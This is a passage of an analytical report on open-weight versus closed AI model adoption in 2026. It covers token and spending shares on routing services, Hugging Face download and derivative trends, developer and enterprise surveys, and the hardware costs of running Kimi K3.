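The four labs' share fell between January and July 2026, even though use of their closed models almost tripled, because use of all other models grew nearly sixteenfold. Those other models accounted for 77% of use in July, but they include closed models from smaller companies. The investor Tunguz measured the share of open models more directly in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. In his snapshot from around the middle of 2026, open models had 69.1% of the tokens that he could assign to a named open or closed model.

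The four labs' share hardly changed in the year after DeepSeek released R1, then fell by almost 40 percentage points in six months. Customers switched in large numbers only when open models could do more of the coding and agent work that uses many tokens. This supports Cloutier and colleagues' view that R1 was used less than its fame suggested.

OpenRouter's traffic has continued to grow. Demirer and colleagues put its total for 2025, up to early December, at just over 100 trillion tokens. It processed 210 trillion in the week to 22 November 2026 alone, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Six of the nine most-used models that week were Chinese and handled 53% of all tokens, while the other three were American and handled 9%. A year earlier, MiniMax's M2 was the only Chinese model in the top nine.

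DeepSeek receives a large part of this traffic. In Yicai Global's figures for the November week, two versions of its V4.1-Flash processed 38% of all tokens. In one week in early December, the ten most-used models in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* processed 147 trillion tokens, and the same two versions accounted for 62% of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the only models in the ten from closed frontier labs, together accounted for 12%. The top-ten figures do not give the open share of the whole platform, because closed models may have a larger share further down the list.

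Weekly rankings are also volatile. Tencent's Hy4 flash lost 65% of its traffic in one week, a fall of about 16 trillion tokens, more than Claude Opus 5.5 processed in total. A free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra ranked ninth with 4.6 trillion tokens, because the ranking counts free and paid tokens equally.

### Most of the tokens, a seventh of the money

Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, publishes shares of both tokens and spending for its own routing service, AI Gateway. In August 2026 open models processed 56% of the gateway's tokens but received only 14% of the spending, as reported by Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. From these shares it is possible to work out how much more an average closed token cost:

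price ratio = (closed spending / closed tokens) / (open spending / open tokens)

price ratio = (0.86 / 0.44) / (0.14 / 0.56) = 7.8

The table applies the same calculation to earlier months, using Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending | Closed price / open price |
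|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% | About 3 or more |
| June | 29% | Under 4% | About 10 or more |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 6.0 |
| August | 56% | 14% | 7.8 |

By October the open share of tokens had passed 70%, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

Vercel calculates the price ratio from developers' list prices, so it ignores any discounts that large customers negotiate. It also counts a model as open only if it comes from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI or Z.ai and is run by its developer. Any traffic to Alibaba's open models or to independent hosts is therefore counted as closed. Since those tokens are usually cheap, the true ratio is probably somewhat higher.

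The ratio compares what customers chose to buy, whereas the 90% difference found by Demirer and colleagues compares similar models. Customers tended to choose open models for cheaper work. In July DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the coding tokens on Vercel's gateway, but Anthropic received over 80% of the money spent on coding. Much of DeepSeek's growth came from personal assistants, where it mainly displaced Google. DeepSeek's overall share of tokens rose from under 1% in April to about 25% in July, while Google's fell from nearly 40% to 11%.

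Anthropic's position hardly weakened during this shift. In June it had 32% of Vercel's tokens and 61% of spending, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. In July it had 30% of tokens and 65% of spending, and in August it had 64% of spending. In July its tokens cost, on average, 4.4 times as much as other developers'.

Spending on Vercel is much more concentrated than token use. In July, Anthropic had 29.8% of tokens, DeepSeek about 25%, OpenAI 12.8% and Google 10.7%, and every other developer had less. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of squared market shares, was about 0.2 for tokens. For spending, Anthropic's 65.1% share alone adds 0.42 to the index. DeepSeek has gained a large share of traffic with its open models, but open models have taken little revenue from Anthropic.

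Open models have taken some share of spending from the closed labs. The four largest frontier labs together received 89% of spending in July, down from at least 93% in each of the previous seven months. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 accounted for the whole increase in spending on open models. Both cost more than eleven times DeepSeek's average price per token, so each customer request brought in much more revenue.

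Vercel argues that nothing locks its customers in, because they can switch models by changing one line of code. In August, Claude Fable 5's share of spending fell from 13.2% to 4.9%, and nine out of ten teams using it cut back. The most common replacement among those teams, according to Kitson, was Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model that costs about half as much per token. Anthropic could therefore keep most of the revenue from customers who leave its most expensive model.

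### Falling prices and more expensive purchases

Demirer and colleagues found that by the end of 2025, the performance of the best 2023 models cost about a thousandth of what it once had. Yet the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant during 2025 because they kept moving to better, more expensive models.

That average has moved more in 2026. On Vercel's gateway, it rose by almost 20% in May, stayed about flat in June, and fell by 13.6% in July and 23.2% in August. The July fall came entirely from customers choosing cheaper models. Vercel calculates that the average would hardly have changed if they had kept June's mix. Customers can also lower the average by choosing cheaper models from the same company. The average OpenAI token cost 42% less in July than in June because most of the company's new traffic went to GPT-5-Nano, its cheapest model on the gateway.

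The mix of open and closed models also explains the fall in the average price in August. The monthly shares and the falls in the average price imply that the average closed token became about 5% more expensive that month and the average open token about 20% cheaper. The overall average fell by more than the open average because so much traffic moved from closed to open models. These figures are approximate because they depend on small differences between published shares, which Vercel sometimes revises.

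By the same calculation, the average price of open tokens rose by at least half in July, because customers began buying GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 alongside DeepSeek's very cheap models. This is the clearest sign in the data that open developers can charge more, though the increase came from new, stronger models rather than higher prices for old ones. The 20% fall in August reversed more than half of the increase.

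Some closed models are also very cheap. Databricks, the data-software company, tested models on coding tasks from its own engineers' work. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 each completed 89.1% of the tasks, but an average task cost $0.05 with Luna and $1.62 with Opus, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). That 32-fold difference in cost is far larger than the average difference between closed and open models on Vercel. DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM-5.3 completed slightly more of the tasks, at 93.1%.

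The split between cheap and expensive tokens also exists within OpenAI. In the first half of September 2026, the company's two premium models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 27% of its tokens on Vercel's gateway but 71% of the spending, Kitson reports. Astra cost twice as much per token as Sol, yet within two days of its arrival it accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models. Much of the apparent difference between open and closed models therefore reflects the difference between routine and difficult work, and most of the expensive models happen to be closed.

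Routine work makes up most of the volume. Tunguz calculates that 84% of OpenRouter's tokens go to models below the state of the art. The six models that process most of those tokens offer about 77% of the frontier's performance by his measure and cost 2.5% as much as Claude Fable 5.

### Whether cheaper tokens raise total demand

A price cut increases total spending if it brings in enough new use. Economists measure how much use responds to price with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is above one, a price cut increases total spending; if it is below one, spending falls, and at exactly one it stays the same.

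Demirer and colleagues estimated a short-run price elasticity of demand just above one, using day-today changes in the prices that different providers charged for the same model on OpenRouter. Because the model is the same, differences in model quality cannot explain the result. However, providers may change their prices in response to demand, and the researchers could not fully rule this out.

With an elasticity of 1.1, a provider that halved its price would sell 2.14 times as much (2^1.1), but its revenue would rise by only 7%. Some of the extra sales would come from other providers of the same model, so a price cut by every provider at once would increase total use by less. Demirer and colleagues therefore doubt that the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource increases its total consumption, applies to tokens in the short run.

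Taboga takes the opposite view of the period after R1, calling it "Jevons paradox in practice". He points to the growth in tokens and to Nvidia's quarterly revenue, which grew from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026.

Lower prices alone cannot explain OpenRouter's growth if the short-run price elasticity of 1.1 is right. Weekly tokens grew about 109-fold between January 2025 and July 2026, which would have required prices to fall by 98.6%. But the average price paid was roughly constant in 2025, when weekly tokens grew about 14-fold. Better models, agents that use many more tokens per task and OpenRouter's own growth as a business are more likely explanations for that year.

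Vercel's figures for July 2026 could also mislead. Tokens rose by 59% while the average price fell by 13.6%, which looks like a price elasticity of about three. But the average price would have been flat if the mix of models had not changed, so much of the increase may have been new work for which customers picked cheap models. Nvidia's revenue is an even less direct measure, because companies also buy chips for training and in expectation of future demand.

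However, day-to-day price changes cannot show how lower prices affect demand over several years. A company may decide to have an agent check every invoice because the work now costs a hundredth of what it did, but comparing two providers on a single day would not capture that decision. Lower prices have probably expanded the market considerably in the long run, but nobody has yet separated this effect from that of better models.

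### How representative the routing services are

Routing services attract customers who want to compare models and switch between them, so they are likely to show a higher open share than the whole market. Databricks provides a useful check because its customers are mostly established companies. Its index uses anonymised data from more than 10,000 organisations. According to Le Monde Informatique, the open share of tokens in the index rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in early November. The open share also rose on Vercel's gateway, where it was more than twice as high.

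Databricks' open share covers only models that it hosts itself, but it includes Llama, Qwen, gpt-oss and Gemma, which Vercel leaves out. Databricks' open share would be even lower under Vercel's narrower definition, so the difference in definitions does not explain the gap between the two companies' figures.

Open models' growth on Databricks has also slowed. Their share reached about 33% in September and then settled at around 31%, while OpenAI was making large price cuts. Le Monde Informatique, citing an analysis by Tunguz, notes that the timing does not prove that the cuts caused the slowdown. That explanation is plausible, since a company that chose an open model only for its price has little reason to stay when a closed model becomes just as cheap.

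Databricks' customers seem more willing to try several suppliers. In July, 64% of them had used only one model provider, and by 2 November that share had fallen to 28%. But the index counts every provider a company has used since 20 July, so a single trial of a second provider permanently removes a company from the one-provider group. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how customers divide their regular work.

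OpenRouter's data omits most of the places where people use AI. Yicai Global lists developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, companies' own machines, consumer apps and web products. Leaving out ChatGPT users and businesses that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic makes the open share look larger, while leaving out companies that run DeepSeek's models on their own computers makes it look smaller. Those companies may leave no public record of their use. Nagle and Yue estimated that OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the inference market in 2025.

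OpenRouter's records leave out much of the use of open models. Fireworks, an American company that runs open models, announced in November 2026 that it was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day for models that customers had adapted for their own use (Lambert, 2026, *How big is the open model economy today?*). That is at least 280 trillion a week, compared with 210 trillion for all of OpenRouter. Lambert expects Fireworks' total, including standard models, to be well above 100 trillion a day, but he calls all measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". The large cloud companies sell both open and closed models but have not published a breakdown that he could use.

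Token counts are also an uneven measure of usage. They combine newly generated text with text that providers have already processed and stored, for which they charge much less. Models also need different numbers of tokens for the same work. Taboga notes that Kimi K3 generated about 130 million output tokens on a standard set of tests, compared with a median of 63 million for other models, so K3 would appear to have about twice the usage of a typical model on the same work.

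Token counts are a poor guide to what inference providers earn. At $0.23 per million tokens, the average price for open models in the 2025 OpenRouter data, 40 trillion tokens a day would bring in about $3.4 billion a year. At $0.05 per million, the same traffic would bring in $730 million. Fireworks' revenue from adapted models could fall outside that range, since its prices depend on the model and the contract.

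Company-wide figures are also difficult to compare. A frontier lab's revenue includes chatbot subscriptions, which Nagle and Yue exclude from the inference market. Moonshot AI, an open-weight developer, had annual recurring revenue of $300 million in June 2026, the month before it launched K3, according to Taboga. That is less than 1% of Nagle and Yue's $35.1 billion valuation of the inference market for 2025.

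## Download records: who builds on which open models

Billing and traffic records miss most people who run a model on their own computers. Download counts capture some of that use, and records of derivative models show which models other developers adapt. Most of these data come from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. This evidence shows fairly clearly that Alibaba's Qwen has replaced Meta's Llama as the usual base for new language models. The size of Qwen's lead is much less certain, because researchers count downloads in very different ways.

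### How two studies count downloads

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's internal logs for AI models of every kind, including image generators and text classifiers. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covered only prominent language models released since ChatGPT. Several members of the first team worked at Hugging Face, and the second team's data grew out of a campaign for more American open models, so both teams had some interest in showing that open models matter.

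| | Longpre and colleagues | Lambert and Brand |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 851,000 of all kinds | About 1,500 language models |
| Period | June 2020 to August 2025 | November 2023 to March 2026 |
| Unit | At most one download per user, model and day | Every request for a model's files |
| Filter for automated traffic | Drops models with under 200 downloads; most trends ignore models over a year old | Removes unusual daily spikes, but only up to July 2025 |
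| Derivatives | Credit goes to the uploader or to the original model, depending on the analysis | Counted separately, by the base model they name |
| Total downloads | 2.2 billion | Over 3 billion |

Suppose a company's testing software fetches the same model 1,000 times a day for a month. If the requests come from one user, Longpre and colleagues would count about 30 downloads, while Lambert and Brand would count 30,000. The spike filter would not remove the repeat downloads, because the traffic is steady.

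Old models attract a lot of this traffic. An automatic test for vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads OPT-125M, a small, outdated model that hardly anyone uses for anything else. Longpre and colleagues therefore count a download in their main trends only if the model is less than a year old. A revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* also includes results with a six-month limit and with no limit. Without a limit, models from before 2023 dominated the results. The one-year rule also discards real use of older models. Llama 3.1 and 3.2 came out in 2024, and AI World reports more than 500 million downloads of them in 2025, some of which the rule would exclude.

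Lambert and Brand's filter has a different weakness, which is that they applied it only to data from before August 2025. It removed days on which a model's downloads were far outside its usual range, because a single spike for one small Qwen model could exceed 10 million, according to Interconnects. Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025, just before the filtering stopped, so spikes may partly explain why the gap later widened.

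Giving credit for derivatives is also difficult. Many people download a repackaged copy of a model, often one that a third party has compressed to fit on a smaller machine (quantised). Longpre and colleagues credit the original developer by following each model's listed parent, then that model's parent, until no parent is listed. The result therefore depends on what uploaders record. For example, DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models of different sizes. In the Hugging Face data behind the study, a derivative of the 1.5-billion-parameter version counts towards Qwen, while a derivative of the 32-billion-parameter version counts towards DeepSeek, presumably because a parent was not listed in the second case.

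### Why the totals cannot be merged

Lambert and Brand count more downloads for 1,500 models than Longpre and colleagues do for 851,000, over a much shorter period. Adding the two totals would count many models twice and mix two different units. Lambert and Brand report over 3 billion downloads for all the models they track, but their breakdown by region adds up to 2.04 billion.

Figures from the same project can differ widely. In the deduplicated logs, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, and American developers had 15.8%. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the United States, using the project's public data, which include repeat downloads. The lower figures also credit uploaders instead of original developers, which probably explains part of the difference. Individual users and international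 online groups account for 58% of downloads in those figures, and many of their uploads are versions of Chinese or American models, so the 17.1% is a poor estimate of how much people use models that originated in China.

Estimates for Qwen alone vary even more. Lambert and Brand counted 942 million Qwen downloads from November 2023 to March 2026. Hugging Face counted 2,045 million in 2026 up to August, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion in six months, and downloads from its own site, ModelScope, might explain some of the excess over Hugging Face's count. Qwen still leads on all three counts. Hugging Face counted 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta that year, according to Fortune (2026).

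Download counts don't measure use directly, because an inference provider can download a model once and serve it to a million customers. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, for example, reached 27.2% of the open-model tokens in Lambert and Brand's OpenRouter data within about a month of its release, without a matching rise in downloads.

### Concentration falls, then rises

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of the downloads in Longpre and colleagues' data. The researchers also report Herfindahl-Hirschman Index values (the sum of squared shares) of about 0.3 and 0.6 for 2021, one for developers and the other for countries. The higher value is presumably for countries, because the index cannot exceed the largest single share, and no developer had 60%.

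Concentration then fell steeply, largely because thousands of hobbyists adapted Stable Diffusion, an image generator released with open weights in 2022, to produce particular artistic styles. Developers outside the top 20 increased their share of downloads from about 20% to over 50%, and companies' share fell from 69% in the period up to 2022 to 37% in 2025. Participation did broaden, but this is weak evidence about competition between developers of large language models.

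In 2025 the index rose again as DeepSeek and Qwen gained share, together accounting for 14% of downloads of models created in the previous year. The rise also appears when the one-year limit is cut to six months. The index was still low, though, since the shares of the leading uploaders that year imply a value of about 0.05. The largest uploader, with 16.4%, was lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models so that they run on ordinary computers.

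### From Llama to Qwen

The change is much larger among language models alone. In Lambert and Brand's data, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. A year earlier, the American total was almost twice the Chinese one. Qwen passed Llama in September 2025, when each had about 325 million downloads, and by March 2026 it had nearly twice as many.

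Derivatives better indicate what developers choose for new work, because someone has to adapt and upload each one. Lambert and Brand identify a derivative by the base model its uploader names. They count only derivatives with more than five downloads and exclude copies that only convert a model into a format for local use. Three developers have led in derivatives, one after another.

| Month | Leading developer | Share of new derivatives | Leader's contribution to the HHI |
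|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Mistral AI | 57% | 0.32 |
| August 2024 | Meta | 44% | 0.19 |
| February 2026 | Alibaba (Qwen) | 69% | 0.48 |

Lambert and Brand say that Qwen became the main base for derivative models in June 2024, but they attribute most of that month's jump to spam. Meta led for the rest of the year. The release of Qwen2.5 in September 2024 is a more convincing turning point. Qwen then took share from both Llama and Mistral AI. In Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, they describe 2025 as the year Qwen replaced Llama as the default.

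Much of Qwen's lead comes from its small models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer had 32.9 million downloads, compared with 32.8 million for OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral AI, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Small models are cheap to adapt and fit on a single machine, and a developer who starts with one can move to a larger Qwen model without changing model families. theCUBE Research argues that a family covering every size is more likely to become a standard than one that competes only at the frontier. DeepSeek, by contrast, has 47% of downloads of models above 250 billion parameters but few derivatives.

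Later counts confirm Qwen's position. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August 2026 report, which counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 4.7 times as many as of Llama, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day. By the end of November there were more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), which implies that the daily rate stayed about the same. Alibaba claims over 300,000 derivatives.

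Qwen is the most common starting point for derivatives, but its lead there may exaggerate its lead in substantial development work. A dataset on Hugging Face lists 134,553 Qwen derivatives, of which 70% are adapters, small add-on files that change a model's behaviour without altering its original weights. An adapter can take little effort to make. Google's models have fewer derivatives in total (74,703) but more fine-tuned ones (32,433, against 28,908 for Qwen).

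### How concentrated an open ecosystem can become

In February 2026, Qwen had 69% of new derivatives and Llama had 11%. These two shares alone give:

HHI ≥ 0.69² + 0.11² = 0.476 + 0.012 = 0.49

The other 20% of derivatives add little to the index. Google's Gemma had about 10% of all derivatives, and no other developer in this group had more, so the full index was between 0.49 and 0.51. A market split evenly between two developers would have an index of 0.50. By this measure, the choice of base model was more concentrated than token use on Vercel's gateway in July 2026, where the index was about 0.2.

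February was unusual because Alibaba had just released Qwen3.5. Lambert and Brand put Qwen's share since May 2025 at 40% or more. With Qwen at 40% and Llama and Gemma at 10% each, the index would be about 0.2. A single month is too little evidence of a permanent near-monopoly, but downloads are clearly becoming more concentrated. In August 2024, when Meta led with 44%, the index could not have exceeded 0.40.

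Chinese models were the base for 70% of new derivatives in February, so all Chinese developers other than Alibaba accounted for about one percentage point. Many Chinese companies publish strong models and compete for attention and paid traffic, but they hardly compete as a base for other people's models. American developers also build on Chinese models. Most American open models above 100 billion parameters released between January and July 2026 were adaptations or conversions of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an account of Hugging Face's summer report.

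Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model, had 2.96 million public models by the end of July 2026, but 1.5% of them accounted for 99.2% of downloads. Open weights allow this kind of concentration because copying is free, so a developer choosing a base model has little reason to pick the second-best one. A popular model also attracts tools and tutorials that make it easier to use.

A dominant open developer has less power than a dominant seller of closed models. Alibaba cannot recall the weights it has published or raise their price, and the two previous leaders lost their positions quickly. Meta's share of new derivatives fell from 44% to 11% in eighteen months. Developers who build on Alibaba's models still depend on it for future releases. The Next Web reports that Alibaba wants to charge the heaviest users of its open models, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access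 to China's best ones.

### Adoption relative to size

Among Hugging Face downloads for which the model's size is known, 83% are of models with under a billion parameters and 1% are of models with over 100 billion, 华尔街见闻 reports. The models that lead capability rankings barely affect total downloads.

Lambert and Brand therefore created the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM), which compares a model with others of similar size at the same age:

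RAM = model's downloads after t days / tenth-highest downloads in its size class after t days

The comparison sorts models into seven size classes and divides each model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model in its class at the same age. Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days, and the tenth-ranked model had 500,000, so its score is 4.8. A score above 1 means that a model would have been in the top ten for its class at that age. Using the tenth-ranked model instead of the average prevents one very popular model from distorting the comparison.

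Some American models do very well on this measure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 19 after two weeks and 11 after 60 days. Among Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5 reached 20 after a month, but DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's earlier GLM-4.7 stayed below 1 throughout Lambert and Brand's monitoring.

The two American models scored high partly because few developers had released popular models in their class, which runs from 100 billion to 250 billion parameters. In that class, gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads by May 2026, and the runner-up, a Mistral AI model from 2024, had 6.1 million. Early scores can also miss later success. DeepSeek V3.2 scored low but had the fourth-most downloads in its class by May. Still, RAM shows that American developers can win users when they release a suitable model, which was not apparent from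 total downloads.

### Less information about training data

As more people downloaded open models, the models came with less information about how they were made. Longpre and colleagues had annotators check 2,875 of the most popular models, accounting for about half of all downloads. Up to 2022, models whose training data were both named and publicly available made up 79.3% of downloads in this sample. Their share fell to 58.5% in 2023, 53.5% in 2024 and 39% in 2025, when models whose developers disclosed nothing about the data made up 43.1%.

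Half the decline had happened by 2023, before DeepSeek or Qwen became widely popular. In the same period, image generators grew from 0.3% to 27.9% of downloads. Text classifiers and similar tools, many of them from research projects, fell from 75% to 28.5%. Part of the decline therefore reflects a change in the kinds of models people wanted, as well as greater secrecy among developers.

The annotators judged a derivative only on the data its maker had added. A quantised copy that mentions no new data therefore counts as undisclosed, even if the original model was fully documented. Quantised models grew from none of the downloads to 12.2%, so they could explain at most about 12 points of the 40-point fall in disclosure. Conversely, a version of Qwen fine-tuned on a public dataset can count as disclosed, although Alibaba has not published Qwen's own training data. Outsiders therefore could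 not necessarily rebuild all the models behind the 39% of downloads counted as disclosed.

### Which models scientists use

Scientific papers offer a check that does not depend on download counts. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched the full text of 21 million papers for language model names. It then used trained classifiers to separate models that researchers used from those they only mentioned, and to remove statements about using AI to help write the paper. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

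About 40% of the papers used a single family of models. Dunivin treats these as the best evidence of what researchers prefer, since a study that compares many models will include the popular ones anyway. OpenAI's GPT family fell from 80.9% of single-family papers in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026, when open-weight families together had 44.0%. Qwen alone had 22.0%, and DeepSeek had 3.0%. Llama peaked at 12.0% in 2025 and then fell to 8.6%.

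Qwen therefore accounts for half of the open-weight choices in these papers, compared with 69% of new derivatives in February. Published papers lag months behind current practice, which may explain part of the difference. The HHI for these open-weight choices is about 0.3.

Researchers at Chinese institutions drove much of the shift. Among papers that used a single model family, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of those from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, after adjusting for date and field. The share among papers with no visible link to China was 9.2%, up from 0.3% in 2023, so Chinese models have also spread abroad. These estimates are less certain than the overall counts because Dunivin could identify an author's country for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen.

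Chinese institutions were no more likely than others to use open-weight models from outside China, such as Llama, with an estimated rate of 15.0% against 18.5% for papers without a link to China. Dunivin concludes that scientists are choosing particular suppliers rather than moving towards open science in general. The decline of Llama and Mistral AI fits this conclusion, since their weights remained as available as before. Openness may still matter for practical reasons, since Anthropic does not sell Claude in China and a downloaded Qwen model needs no foreign account.

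## Surveys and hardware costs: who can use an open model

Turning an open-weight model into a working product takes hardware, staff and time. In a 2026 survey, more developers used open models than closed ones, but they put the open ones into production less often. One obstacle is cost, as hardware that can run Kimi K3 rents for more than half a million dollars a year. In 2025, the best models that fit on a single gaming GPU were six to twelve months behind the frontier.

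### What developers use and what they put into production

In May 2026 the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers worldwide who were adding AI to their applications. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 79% of these developers used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% only closed ones.

Among developers using open models, 51% ran them in production, meaning in a finished product that people rely on, compared with 63% among developers using closed models. The gap is smaller as a share of everyone surveyed, because more developers used open models (79%) than closed ones (71%). About 40% of all respondents ran an open model in production, and about 45% ran a closed one.

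The gap in production use between closed and open models appears mostly at large companies. Among professional developers using closed models, 54% at businesses with 2 to 50 employees had them in production, compared with 73% at companies with more than 1,000 employees. For open models, the rate was between 53% and 57% at every company size. SlashData argues that money and expertise can't be the main barrier, because large companies have more of both, and blames immature tools for hosting and upgrading open models.

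Large companies also have stricter compliance rules, which could produce the same flat line. Closed services usually come with the security certifications these companies ask for. SlashData carried out the survey for Mozilla, which reported that security, privacy and compliance came second among the obstacles that 1,411 respondents named.

| Obstacle | Respondents naming it |
|---|---|
| High infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
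| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Model performance not good enough | 17% |
| No major challenges | 12% |

SlashData's explanation has some support. Developers who had given up on open models named operational problems more often than those still using them, but named cost and compliance about as often. That comparison leaves out companies whose rules stopped them from trying open models at all. Obstacles also vary by region more than Mozilla's summary suggests. Security worried 39% of respondents in South Asia but 18% in Greater China, where 89% of developers used open models.

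Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, and its announcement of the results urged readers to "be owners, not renters". A more basic problem is that respondents may not know which of their models are open. In a September 2026 survey of 102 people at or advising organisations with at least 100 employees, 27% of those who answered could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight, according to VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026). Developers probably know better than managers, but the 79% still includes anyone who says they use open models, however little.

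### Surveys of company spending

The widely repeated claim that three providers account for 88% of American companies' use of AI through APIs comes from *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern et al., 2025). Its publisher, the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures, has invested in Anthropic and OpenRouter. Tully, Redfern and colleagues asked 495 US decision-makers in November 2025 what share of their AI workloads used each model. They weighted the answers by the size of each customer's applications and checked them against published financial figures where they could.

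Anthropic's share was 40%, OpenAI's 27% and Google's 21%. The report describes these as shares of both usage and spending, because it estimated spending from usage. They cover only API use by American companies, so they exclude a bank that runs Llama on its own servers.

People with opposite interests have used the 88% figure. For Menlo, it showed the success of a company it had invested in. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), written by an employee of the open-model developer Reflection, cites it as evidence of a dangerous concentration that open models could reduce.

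Another investor's survey produced a very different ranking. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* put OpenAI's share of spending at about 56% among the technology chiefs it surveyed, twice Menlo's estimate. Much of the difference may arise because a16z's sample appears to exclude AI coding start-ups, many of which are large Anthropic customers. In both surveys, a few closed labs receive most of the money, but neither survey is reliable enough to establish which lab leads.

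Menlo repeated its survey in September 2026, commissioning the polling company Morning Consult to question about 400 decision-makers. In Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), Anthropic's share of API spending rose to 55% and OpenAI's to 31%, while Google's fell to 9%, giving the three a combined 95%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index calculated from Menlo's figures rose from about 0.28 to about 0.41, so by this measure spending became more concentrated in the same year that open models improved and spread.

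Open models' share of American companies' tokens also rose, from 11% to 19%, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. According to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), Menlo put the average price per million tokens at $0.13 for open models and about $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19% of the tokens would account for about 4% of spending. Open models' share of tokens is much lower at these companies than on the routing services.

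The biggest change was in which open models companies paid for. In November 2025, Chinese models made up about a tenth of American companies' open-model use, and Tully and colleagues wrote that buyers were particularly cautious about them. Ten months later, Chinese models received 89% of spending on open models. Moonshot AI's Kimi alone received 61%, while Llama received 7%. The first figure measures use and the second measures spending, so Kimi's relatively high prices exaggerate the change, but the caution that Menlo reported in 2025 still did not last long.

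In a survey by the consulting firm Capgemini, 58% of the 259 executives who answered a question about their choice of models expected to use more open-weight AI, according to EconoTimes' *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect More Open-Weight AI Use* (2026). In the wider survey, 59% said their AI spending was significantly above expectations or budget, which gives them a reason to look for cheaper options. Capgemini earns money by helping companies install such systems.

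### What it takes to run Kimi K3

The memory that a model's weights need follows from its size:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Storing each parameter with fewer bits saves memory but can make a model less accurate. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them stored at 4 bits, or half a byte, so its weights should take about 1.4 terabytes. A user would need at least eighteen 80-gigabyte chips to hold them.

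The actual requirement is higher because the 4-bit format stores extra scaling numbers and some parts of the model use more bits. The cloud company Hyperstack measured the download at 1,561 gigabytes, an average of about 4.5 bits per parameter, so the weights alone need twenty 80-gigabyte chips. Running the model also takes working memory for the text it is processing.

| Set-up | Chips | Total memory |
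|---|---|---|
| Weights at exactly 4 bits | 18 with 80 GB | 1,440 GB |
| Weights as published | 20 with 80 GB | 1,600 GB |
| Two machines with Nvidia H200 chips | 16 with 141 GB | 2,256 GB |
| One machine with Nvidia B300 chips | 8 with 288 GB | 2,304 GB |

These figures are minimums. vLLM's instructions for Moonshot AI's K3 recommend more than one machine for production traffic, and the setup in Nvidia's guide uses 32 H200 chips. The model card, as quoted by the cloud company Spheron, recommends 64 or more accelerators.

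One user's account, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes some of the deployment problems that developers complain about. The weights took up about 103 gigabytes on each chip, leaving 38 for everything else. The instructions for vLLM, a program for running models, list the H200 as verified, but a memory bug prevented vLLM from loading the model, and the user had to switch to SGLang. A customer using Moonshot AI's API would not have encountered the bug.

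Hyperstack ran K3 for $64 an hour at its "spot" price, a discounted rate for spare capacity. A full year at that rate costs about $561,000. Through Moonshot AI's API, a question with 2,000 input tokens and a 500-token answer costs 1.35 cents. Renting the hardware is cheaper only above about 4,700 such questions an hour, around the clock, provided the machine can handle that many. If it sits idle half the time, it must handle about 9,500 an hour during the other half to break even.

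In the VentureBeat survey, 81% of organisations running AI in production said the chips they used were idle at least half the time. The sample is small, but the result suggests that many companies would find it hard to match the price of an inference provider, which can keep its chips busy with requests from many customers. For most organisations, using K3 therefore means buying it as a service, as they would a closed model.

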